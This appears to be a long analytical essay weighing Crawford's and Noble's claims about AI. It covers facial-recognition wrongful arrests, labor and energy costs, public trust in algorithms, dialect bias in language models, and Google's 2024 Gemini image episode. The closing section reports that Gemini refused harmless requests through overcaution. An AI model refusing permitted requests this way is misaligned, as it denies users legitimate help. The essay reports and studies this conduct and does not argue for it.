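CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In September 2026, a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over a false match, alleging that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The next month, McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, described Florida officers who treated a list of possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

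According to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treats a face recognition match only as a lead, but a detective there arrested him for check fraud in 2024 without properly verifying his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability, which may make other officers more careful than a written policy did.

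The appearance claim would predict these arrests if officers trust a computer's match more than an anonymous tip. But the detectives may just have been in a hurry, and there is no evidence in these cases of what any of them believed about computers.

Immigration agents seem to give a match even more weight. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street by their faces. According to a government document the site obtained, people could not refuse to be photographed, and the agency would keep the photographs for 15 years. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told his committee's staff that a match was "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate, which is the kind of evidence that freed Osorio.

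### Crawford on the state

Crawford's chapter on the state begins with the intelligence agencies documented in the Snowden archive, which collected huge amounts of data from phones and computers and searched it for anomalies. She argues that companies have since sold similar methods to city police and immigration officers. Her main example is Palantir, a data company that started with money from the CIA's investment firm and later designed software to manage deportations. One Palantir patent application describes an app for photographing people during brief encounters and checking their faces against all available databases, which is close to what Mobile Fortify does.

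The strongest evidence in the chapter comes from Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who spent more than two years observing Los Angeles police use Palantir's software. Officers gave people points and watched those with many points more closely. This led to more stops, and each stop added points. One officer called the system "just math". Brayne's account supports all three claims, since the points reflected the existing pattern of policing, directed more policing at the same people, and looked objective to at least one officer.

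Crawford also describes private databases that let the government avoid its own rules. Vigilant Solutions photographs license plates with cameras on cars and light poles and in parking lots, and sells the records. ICE bought access to 5 billion records from private businesses and 1.5 billion from local police. The agency's privacy policy limits what it may collect near schools and churches, but ICE did not collect these records itself. Vigilant has since added face recognition.

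Crawford's military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google won the first contract in 2017. More than 3,100 employees protested, and the company withdrew and promised not to build weapons. Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, said the employees worried that the military would use their work "to kill people incorrectly". Crawford thinks this wording conveniently replaced the question of whether AI should help to kill people with the question of how accurately it does so. She was right to doubt how firm the promise was, because Google dropped it in February 2025.

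### Whether equal accuracy would be enough

Crawford's argument implies that face recognition would serve those who already hold power even if it worked equally well on everyone. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) repeats a similar, long-standing view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is fully accurate.

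The arithmetic partly supports her. Suppose Hill and River have equal populations, but police have patrolled River more heavily and hold photographs of 2,000 people there and 500 from Hill. Their program has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for both neighborhoods, and false matches occur only between people from the same neighborhood. A search for a River offender who isn't in the database will then point to an innocent person about 2 percent of the time, and a search for a Hill offender 0.5 percent of the time. Correct matches are uneven too, since a River burglar is more likely than a Hill burglar to have a photograph on file. The police could even this out by searching everyone's driver's license, but that would make everyone with a license a potential suspect in every search.

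But River also has burglary victims, who gain if the police catch the right person. In 2018 a man who had killed five people at a newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, would not give his name, and police identified him with the state's face recognition system. London's Metropolitan Police credited live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced ten false alerts, though eight of those involved Black people.

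Without face recognition software, police often rely on eyewitnesses. The Innocence Project counts eyewitness mistakes as a factor in about 69 percent of the American wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. A careful department that uses a software match only to decide where to look for evidence could plausibly arrest fewer innocent people than one that relies on witnesses.

Face recognition has also cleared a defendant. Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide in Florida after a 2017 crash that killed his friend. He said the friend had been driving, but he could not find the stranger who had pulled him from the passenger seat. His lawyer persuaded Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, to let the defense use its software. It identified the stranger from police video almost immediately, and prosecutors dropped the case. The software was accurate enough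 to help either side, but the police had access as customers, while Conlyn depended on the company's permission. This supports a narrower version of Crawford's claim, in which access to the software matters as much as its accuracy.

Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues have looked twice for the effect on arrests that the maintenance claim predicts, with different results. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), they found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates in cities where police used facial recognition. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), they followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that adopting the technology reduced homicide and other serious violence without widening racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. The later study is better evidence of cause and effect because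 it tracked cities before and after adoption. But its finding on racial gaps covers only violent crime, so it doesn't apply to arrests like those of Williams, over stolen watches, and Osorio, over a check.

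## The labor, minerals and electricity behind AI

Even a face recognition program that never made a mistake would need mined metal, electricity and pictures labeled by people. In her chapters "Earth" and "Labor", Crawford argues that AI seems weightless because the mining, power generation and labeling happen out of sight. The phrase "the cloud" suggests something light and clean, and the computers stand in plain buildings that few people notice. She uses "extraction" to mean taking the minerals, labor and data that AI depends on. She says its burdens fall largely on people with little control over it, such as miners, warehouse staff and pieceworkers.

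This differs from bias in a system's outputs because the hierarchy lies in who owns the equipment and who suffers the harm. The college's random draw for scholarships would still treat River's applicants fairly even if the power station supplying its electricity stood next to River's school. The encoding claim covers such cases, since it includes ownership. The appearance claim changes somewhat, because people fail to see the work and materials rather than a slant in the results. Testing the argument requires measuring the harm, finding out who suffers it and working out how much of it AI causes. Crawford says a good deal about the first two but very little about the third.

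### Lithium, tin and rare earths

Silver Peak, where Crawford starts, was the only working lithium mine in the United States when she wrote. She calls it a place "where the stuff of AI is made", but her own figures suggest that its lithium matters much more for cars. She gives about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium for a smartphone battery and 138 pounds for a Tesla Model S, as much as in some 7,400 phones. She also cites an estimate that Tesla alone accounted for half the world's consumption of lithium hydroxide. (The 138 pounds is probably the weight of lithium carbonate, a compound, since a car battery holds far less of the pure metal.)

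The link between lithium and AI has become stronger since then. An AI data center's power draw can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so operators are adding lithium-ion batteries to smooth the load. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). These batteries add new demand for lithium, but the forecast doesn't show AI's share of the world total.

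Crawford's examples from Asia are better evidence that the harm is hard to see. Near Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, an artificial lake holds more than 180 million tons of waste from processing rare earths, metals used in speakers, hard drives and many other parts. On the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, unofficial miners dive to the seabed for tin, breathing through tubes. Middlemen mix their tin with ore from authorized mines, and some of it reaches the suppliers of Apple and Amazon. Intel, which has more than 16,000 suppliers, needed over four years to gain a basic understanding of its own supply chain. A person who buys a laptop could not do the same. But these metals go into almost all electronics, so AI is responsible for only some of the harm.

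Atlas of AI compares today's mining to the Victorian trade in gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated undersea telegraph cables, but at least one of Crawford's numbers is badly wrong. She writes that one ton of the latex took about 900,000 trees. On the same page she says a mature tree yielded around 11 ounces, or about 2,900 trees per ton. The first transatlantic cable needed 250 tons, or some 730,000 trees, so her 900,000 is probably an estimate for the whole cable. The mistake doesn't affect her main point, that the trade all but wiped out the tree by the 1880s.

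### The rate at Amazon

At an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, Crawford watched robots carry shelves to workers, who picked out the items customers had ordered. Shifts lasted ten hours, with an unpaid half-hour meal break and only 15 minutes of other time allowed off task. Many workers wore knee braces or wrist guards, and her guide pointed out vending machines stocked with painkillers. She formed this impression without counting the braces or comparing Amazon with other warehouses.

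Crawford's stronger evidence concerns "the rate", Amazon's measure of how fast each person works. Abdi Muse, who runs a Minneapolis group that speaks for East African workers, told her that anyone whose rate fell three times lost the job, and that people skipped bathroom breaks to keep up. When workers in Minnesota protested, Amazon agreed to discuss other issues, but according to Muse, its representatives said, "the rate is our business model." Crawford explains that local supervisors couldn't have given way, because executives and engineers in Seattle had set the rate and built it into the company's software. If so, the software helped keep the people affected by the rate from influencing it, which is close to the maintenance claim.

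Better figures on injuries came in December 2024, when the staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon disputed the report. State laws now also limit the rate, which Amazon had told its workers it could not change. A 2023 Minnesota law requires large warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing and bars quotas that leave no time for the bathroom. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 under a similar law, though the company denied having fixed quotas.

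One objection is that the warehouse ships detergent and phone cases, not AI. Crawford herself describes at length how employers timed workers long before computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", was using stopwatches in the late nineteenth century. Production targets don't require machine learning, and she concedes that some employers' tracking systems are fairly simple programs. She replies that employers can now watch workers more closely. A supervisor with a stopwatch could time one person for a few minutes, while a scanner can time everybody all day. That seems right, but it makes the warehouse an example of computerized management in general, with AI as one part of it.

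Crawford also overstates how much secure work has disappeared. She writes that 94 percent of new American jobs between 2005 and 2015 were outside regular full-time employment. That figure comes from the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who had already concluded in 2019 that their survey greatly exaggerated the trend.

### Piecework on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website that supplied ImageNet's labelers, is named after a chess-playing "machine" of 1770 with a human player hidden inside. Amazon built the site after its software failed to spot duplicate product pages, and launched it in 2005. The customer sets the price of each task, and workers can only accept or decline it. They therefore have even less bargaining power than Crawford suggests when she says they bid against one another for tasks.

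Crawford cites a United Nations survey of 3,500 workers in 75 countries who used sites like Mechanical Turk. A substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated. In 2018, Kotaro Hara and colleagues analyzed 3.8 million tasks on Mechanical Turk and estimated a median wage of about $2 an hour. They included the time workers spent looking for tasks and doing work that customers then rejected, which the price per task leaves out.

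Some companies have gone further and passed off human work as software. The start-up x.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's company) sold an assistant called Amy that it said could "magically schedule meetings". Contract workers were checking and rewriting Amy's emails, sometimes in 14-hour shifts. This is the clearest example of a false appearance in the two chapters, since customers had no way of knowing that people were reading their mail. The company faked automation, though, and customers needn't have thought Amy impartial.

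### Data workers in Kenya

Outsourcing firms now employ many people to do similar work in offices. CBS News describes labelers in Kenya who spent eight hours a day drawing boxes around objects in photographs and videos. It also lists India, the Philippines and Venezuela among the other countries where people do such work. In *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, from In These Times, a researcher for Fairwork, which rates digital employers, says one East African center was like a "digital sweatshop".

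For *Life After Meta* (2026), WageIndicator, which researches wages, surveyed Kenyan data workers with the Data Labelers Association, a local workers' group. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,800 shillings from their main platform or employer, and men about 26,100 (around $200). Adjusted for hours, the pay of 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men met the minimum wage for similar jobs, so longer hours probably explain some of the men's higher monthly pay. But only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of their living and working costs. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future.

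Only 57 people, all volunteers, completed the survey, at a time when employers were laying off staff. The results are a rough guide to pay, but they can't represent the whole Kenyan workforce.

The layoffs came after Meta, the owner of Facebook, decided to end its contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing firm. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported in April that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama had also worked for OpenAI. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for people to label violent and sexual text, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. The labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said its fee also had to cover other costs, which is reasonable, but little of the fee reached the labelers.

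Contracts of this kind also make it hard to establish who is liable when the work harms someone. Thirty people who had screened content for Meta sued it and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Meta has argued that moderators can't sue it in Kenya because it did not employ them directly, the journalist Kiprono reports. In November 2026, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A worker who wins damages from Sama may find little left to collect, so compensation would depend largely on whether the courts hold Meta responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) treated that question as unsettled later the same month.

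These lawsuits are weaker evidence about AI than they appear, because social networks would need moderators to remove violent posts even if nobody used their decisions to train software. Crawford counts moderators among the hidden workers behind AI, but much of the harm the moderators describe comes from Facebook's business.

Kenyan workers have organized. The Data Labelers Association signed up 339 people in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 members by June 2026. It is working with government ministries to draft a code of conduct for employers (WageIndicator, *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*). One large firm, CloudFactory, now offers contracts of three and six months on new projects. That such short contracts count as progress suggests that earlier terms were poor. Tech workers also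 challenged a business law in court in 2025, arguing that it would put foreign investment ahead of their rights (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*).

### Whether the jobs beat the alternatives

Defenders of outsourcing say that a wage that looks terrible in California may be decent in Nairobi. The Kenyan survey partly supports them, since most respondents made at least the local minimum wage. The layoffs after Meta's contract ended also lend them some support. The association met many people who could no longer afford to live in the city, which suggests they had no better work to move to. Joan Kinyua, the association's president, used to label data herself and recalls that the pay was low, "but at least I was earning something."

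But a job can be better than unemployment and still be a bad deal. The workers carry most of the risk, because a customer abroad can cancel a contract that a thousand people depend on. Those who work from home also pay for their own electricity and internet access. Edwin Mwaura, who has labeled data for eight years, says that ordinary employers don't value his experience.

Whether data labeling helps maintain the social hierarchy therefore depends on what the job is compared with. It raises a Kenyan graduate's income compared with having no job, and in that comparison it does nothing to keep the old ranking in place. But the graduate is much poorer than they would be under a contract that passed on even $4 of the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid. Crawford has the second comparison in mind and the industry's defenders the first, so both can be right about the same job.

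### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, according to the IEA. That was 17 percent more than in 2024. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today.

Crawford was right that data centers' electricity use would grow quickly, but some of the forecasts she cited were far too high. One, from a Swedish team, predicted that demand would rise about fifteenfold by 2030. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the total for 2024 at 415 terawatt-hours, after five years of growth at 12 percent a year. That implies about 235 terawatt-hours in 2019, and the agency's forecast for 2030 is roughly four times that.

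Crawford also writes that running a single language model produced more than 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. The estimate, by Emma Strubell and colleagues, was actually for an automated search that trained and compared many versions of a model. In 2021, Google researchers with access to the details of that search calculated that it had emitted 1/88 as much as estimated.

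The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering a simple text question now typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. Total energy use keeps rising because more people are using AI, and for bigger jobs. Generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer.

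Crawford says that most data centers are far from major population centers, which helps people to forget them. But 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026). They also get political attention, since residents in many places now campaign against them.

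Who pays for the power is less clear. A large new data center can force a utility to build lines and power stations, and other customers may share the cost. But where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs. The IEA concludes that data centers don't necessarily raise prices, and that policymakers decide how to divide the costs. If the location of data centers is any guide, the benefits are uneven. In 2024, data centers in the United States used about 540 kilowatt-hours per resident, compared with less than one in Africa.

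### Dividing the total between AI and everything else

Data centers also handle email, banking, films and shopping, so the 485 terawatt-hours is not a figure for AI. The IEA's published numbers make it possible to estimate AI's part. Let A be the electricity that AI-focused data centers used in 2025, and C the electricity that conventional ones used. The agency expects A to triple by 2030, and a chart in Kauf's presentation shows C growing by 40 percent. So, in terawatt-hours:

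A + C = 485

3A + 1.4C = 950

Solving the two equations gives A = 169 and C = 316, so AI-focused centers used about 35 percent of the total.

Measuring AI's share by growth gives a very different number from the same data. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, from about 113 to 169 terawatt-hours, an increase of 56. Use by all data centers rose by about 70 terawatt-hours. By this measure, AI accounted for 80 percent of that year's increase.

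A third method is to count machines instead of buildings. The IEA expects accelerated servers, the specialized computers that mostly run AI, to account for almost half of the growth in data centers' electricity use between 2024 and 2030. It expects conventional servers to account for about 20 percent, and cooling, storage and other shared equipment for the remaining 30 percent or so. If that 30 percent is split between the two kinds of server in proportion to their own shares, AI's share rises to about 70 percent.

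| What counts as AI's electricity | AI's share |
|---|---|
| All use at AI-focused data centers, 2025 | 35% |
| Growth at AI-focused data centers during 2025 | 80% |
| Growth in accelerated servers alone, 2024–2030 | Almost 50% |
| The same, with a part of the shared equipment | About 70% |

These results are rough, because the inputs are rounded and an AI-focused center may also do other work. A company could honestly quote the first row and a campaigner the second, but which measure is better depends on the question. A town deciding whether to blame AI for a new power station should look at growth, since servers for older services such as email were already running. The share of total use is better for estimating AI's part of today's emissions. Neither measure is much help to an individual who wants to know the effect of asking a chatbot a question. If simple AI text queries replaced every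 ordinary web search in the world, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use now.

### Water

Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water, and most power stations also use water, so published figures vary widely depending on whether they include the power stations. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion. The on-site water is roughly what 160,000 American households use in a year, at 300 gallons a day each. Both figures include computing other than AI.

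The same problem affects figures for a single question. In 2025 Google said that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops, counting only the water that cools its data centers. An earlier estimate by Shaolei Ren and colleagues put GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, at 10 to 50 milliliters per answer, including the water that power stations used. The figures differ partly because GPT-3 was less efficient and partly because they cover different uses of water.

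Crawford's example of water use is a National Security Agency data center in Bluffdale, Utah, which the city supplied with water at below-average rates during a drought. She gives an estimate of 1.7 million gallons a day, enough for about 5,700 households, and says the agency at first refused to release the real number. But she doesn't say what the real number was, or how much of the center's work involved AI. The journalist Karen Hao made a worse mistake in *Empire of AI* (2025), overstating a planned Chilean data center's water use, relative to that of local residents, by a factor of about a thousand because of a confusion between liters and cubic meters. She later corrected it.

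Data centers can use a large share of a town's water even though, as skeptics note, their national total is small compared with farming's. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water supply in 2021. The public knows this only because a newspaper, *The Oregonian*, requested the records and the city, which had sued to keep them secret, gave up after 13 months.

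## Chatbots and public belief in neutral computers

Readers expect a newspaper editorial to take a side because it carries an owner's name and has a tone of voice. Search results appear in a fraction of a second as a plain list, with no name or tone of voice. A chatbot's answer looks even more settled because it is a single piece of fluent prose with no other answers beside it. According to the appearance claim, people take such output to be neutral, so they are slower to challenge it.

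Mathematical language also makes computers seem neutral. In the student paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page called PageRank an "objective measure" of a page's importance. Noble quotes the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who likened the mathematical models used in business to gods because only specialists could see how they worked and nobody could appeal the results. Crawford calls a similar attitude to AI "enchanted determinism", the belief that a system is too magical to explain but can make predictions with certainty.

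Companies encourage the belief that computers are neutral when they describe a harmful result as a glitch, or as "computer generated", which was Google's defense of its results for "Jew". A glitch is an exception, so the word implies that the system is neutral the rest of the time. Noble and Crawford give good examples of companies talking like this, but neither tested whether the public believes it, and Noble relied on opinion polls for that.

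### Noble's survey figures

Noble's main evidence is Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012). Of Americans who used search engines, 66 percent called them a fair and unbiased source of information, and 73 percent thought most or all of the results they got were accurate and trustworthy. She mixes these figures with others from an older Pew report, Fallows's *Search Engine Users* (2005), which was based on telephone interviews from May and June 2004. She dates only some of the older figures and gets a few of them wrong.

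| Noble's version | Pew's reports |
|---|---|
| 73% find most or all results accurate | The same, in 2012 |
| 66% call search engines fair and unbiased, up from 64% | 66% in 2012, down from 68% in 2004 |
| 62% don't know that some results are paid (no date given) | The same, but in 2004 |
| 8% can always tell which results are paid | 18%, in 2004 |
| 59% of all Americans search every day | 59% of internet users search on a given day, in 2012 |

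The 64 percent in her list covered only people who searched at least daily. The figure for all searchers in 2004 was 68 percent, so there was no increase, and Pew reported that opinion had not changed. The 8 percent is probably a misprint for 18 percent. In 2004, 38 percent of searchers knew that some results were paid, and 47 percent of those, or about 18 percent of all searchers, said they could always tell which.

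Noble also contrasts the 70 percent who accepted paid results in the older survey with the majority who disliked targeted advertising in 2012. The surveys asked different questions, so the contrast does not necessarily show that opinion changed. A person can accept that a shop pays for a place on the page and still object to the search engine recording their searches.

None of this damages her main point, because two-thirds of searchers did call search engines fair and unbiased. But the question did not mention race or sex, and Pew did not ask what people understood by "unbiased", so some may have been thinking of political parties or advertisers. Daily users, who knew search engines best, also trusted them less. In 2004, 64 percent of them called search engines unbiased, compared with 71 percent of occasional users.

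People's behavior suggests more trust than their answers do. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues at Cornell tracked students' eyes while they used Google, and secretly reversed the order of some results. The students still tended to click on links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. Noble cites an early version of Epstein and Robertson's experiments on voters, in which 75 percent of participants did not notice that the researchers had manipulated the ranking. Neither finding proves that people believed computers were neutral, and the students may have clicked on the top links because that was quickest.

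### What Americans say about AI

The results of recent polls are very different from Pew's. In June 2025 Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* asked 1,000 adults whether tools such as ChatGPT were "neutral". Thirty-nine percent said no, 35 percent said yes, and the rest were unsure. The "yes" answer also said that everything depends on how people use the tool, which may have attracted some who simply dislike blaming technology.

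YouGov (2026) found that 32 percent of American adults said they trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal to make unbiased decisions, while 56 percent trusted it not much or not at all. Forty-seven percent trusted it to give accurate information. In June, 57 percent of voters in a Center Square poll had little or no trust in AI for accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, according to Power 107's *Poll*.

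These polls asked about AI, and Pew's asked about search engines, so the difference in their results doesn't measure a decline. But the newer results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most Americans in 2026 regard computers as neutral. Conservatives who complain of "woke AI" have helped to spread the suspicion that computers are biased, though the bias they allege is the opposite of the one Noble describes.

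Distrust has not kept people from using AI products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results and about half use chatbots. About half of people who have seen the summaries have at least some trust in them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. In a July poll by YouGov (2026), 44 percent said AI was better than humans at answering factual questions, and 18 percent said it was worse. A person who tells a pollster that AI is biased may still accept its summary of a news story without opening a link. The claim that technical systems appear neutral might still hold in a weaker form, in which people rely on the output from habit, whatever they think of AI in general.

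Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final choice, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Roughly half would not use it for such decisions at all. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most people would want a human involved with medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate.

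The answers change again when pollsters ask people to compare a computer with a human. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), Pew found that 47 percent of Americans thought AI would do better than people at evaluating all job applicants the same way, while 15 percent thought it would do worse. Among those who considered racial bias in hiring a problem, 53 percent thought more use of AI would reduce the bias and 13 percent thought it would make the bias worse. Yet 71 percent of Americans overall opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision.

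These opinions are compatible. Someone can think a hiring program is biased, think a hiring manager is worse, and still want the manager to decide because a manager will listen to an explanation. The phrase "in the same way" also limits the question to procedural neutrality, so it doesn't cover who gets the job.

### Experiments on trusting a machine

Experiments can separate the effect of a computer's reputation from the quality of its advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. The researchers told half the participants that the number came from an algorithm and the other half that it was the average guess of other people.

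The study measured how far participants moved toward the advice, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full acceptance). They moved 0.45 of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have ended up at 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. Participants relied more on the algorithm, though not completely, and this preference shrank when they had to choose between its estimate and their own.

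Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and could bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first study, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had watched it make forecasts, including wrong ones. Seeing the model at work made people less willing to bet on it even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

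The two results are consistent if people trust an untried machine until they see it make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants could see the mistakes because they learned the right answers, which a search engine's users seldom do. A girl who gets a poor page of results can't see the better pages it left out, and the students who watched Noble's classroom demonstration blamed themselves at first. People can therefore keep trusting a search engine for longer than a weather forecast, even if the search engine is wrong more often.

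*Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021), by Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli, comes closer to testing the appearance claim. They described decisions that produced unequal results by sex or race and said that either a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants, even those from the groups that did worse, were less likely to see bias when an algorithm had decided, and assumed that it applied its rules regardless of who the applicant was. Those who read about an algorithm were also more willing to endorse the stereotype that matched the unequal result, and less willing to act against it.

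Someone who believes the decision was fair will take a gap between men and women as evidence of a difference between them rather than of bias. The experiment shows how the appearance of neutrality could help maintain social hierarchy, though it used invented decisions and measured only what participants said they would do.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested how people react when they know a decision was unfair. In eight studies with more than 3,900 participants, including technology workers in Norway, they described a company whose hiring discriminated by gender and varied whether an algorithm or a human caused the discrimination. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

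Participants saw discrimination by an algorithm as less immoral because they did not think an algorithm could be motivated by prejudice. This is a reasonable judgment of the program, since software has no dislike of women. But the company chose the program, and its lack of malice does not help a woman who loses a job because of it. Bigman and colleagues also found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did, so using an algorithm seems to weaken praise as well as blame.

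These experiments support the appearance claim better than the polls do, but they also suggest revising it. A machine can shield a company from anger even if nobody thinks its results are fair, because people look for a culprit and don't find one. However, the studies used short written scenarios. In real cases, people may learn who is responsible from a victim, a journalist or a lawsuit.

### The matched-dialect test

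Chatbots can also look neutral by speaking politely about every group. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed how misleading this politeness can be. They adapted a method that psychologists had used on people since about 1960, when listeners in Montreal judged recordings of speakers without knowing that they were hearing the same people in both English and French.

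Hofmann and colleagues used about 2,000 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, and the other said the same thing in standard American English. For example, one had "they be feelin too real" where the other had "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this is…" and recorded the probability the language model gave to each adjective on a list as the next word.

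For each adjective, they calculated

score = the average, over all pairs, of log[P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

A score of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 3 percent after the African American version and 2 percent after the standard one. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.5, which is about 0.41, so the model associates "lazy" more with the African American version. Because the two texts have the same meaning, the difference must come from how the speaker talks.

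OpenAI's GPT-4 produced favorable words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the researchers asked openly about Black people. For speakers of the dialect, its strongest associations included "aggressive" and "ignorant". The adjectives came from studies of Americans' stereotypes, the first done in 1933, so the results could be compared with human opinion. The models' hidden stereotypes most resembled those Americans expressed before the civil rights movement.

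The study used the same method to test decisions. Across its five families of models, speakers of African American English were assigned less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the crime was murder and the choice was between life in prison and death, the models sentenced 27.7 percent of dialect speakers to death, compared with 22.8 percent of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure bias in the models, not an effect on defendants. A more realistic danger is that an employer will ask a chatbot to rank applicants' messages.

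Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to nonstandard writing in general. They tried other dialects and randomly altered standard English, and neither explained the pattern. They also found that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to get better ratings, improved the models' explicit statements about Black people but did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect. This is probably because raters mark down insults to a racial group, but nobody had asked them to look for a lower opinion of a person who says "they be".

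*Rejected Dialects* (2025), by Joel Mire and colleagues, found a related problem in the feedback step. In place of human raters, developers often use a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often, on average, for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. They often gave these texts lower scores, and they favored replies in mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American Language. Training a chatbot with such a model would tend to strengthen the bias.

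*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, found overt prejudice when it compared seven regional dialects with standard German. All the models tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits and carried this bias into decisions about them. Labeling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than using the dialect itself, the reverse of the American pattern. Companies have worked hard on their models' statements about race but have apparently paid less attention to German dialect speakers.

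The percentages from 2024 are too old to describe the chatbots on sale at the end of 2026. The method is still useful because it doesn't depend on a model's output about itself. It also provides stronger evidence for the encoding claim than a collection of offensive answers does, since the matched pairs hold the meaning constant.

### The Gemini images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 and got images that included a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi-style uniforms. Gemini also drew Black and Native American versions of the American founders and refused some requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable".

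The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google's search business, explained that Google had tuned the program to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a football player may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. In August 2024, Google began to let users generate pictures of people again, with a newer model.

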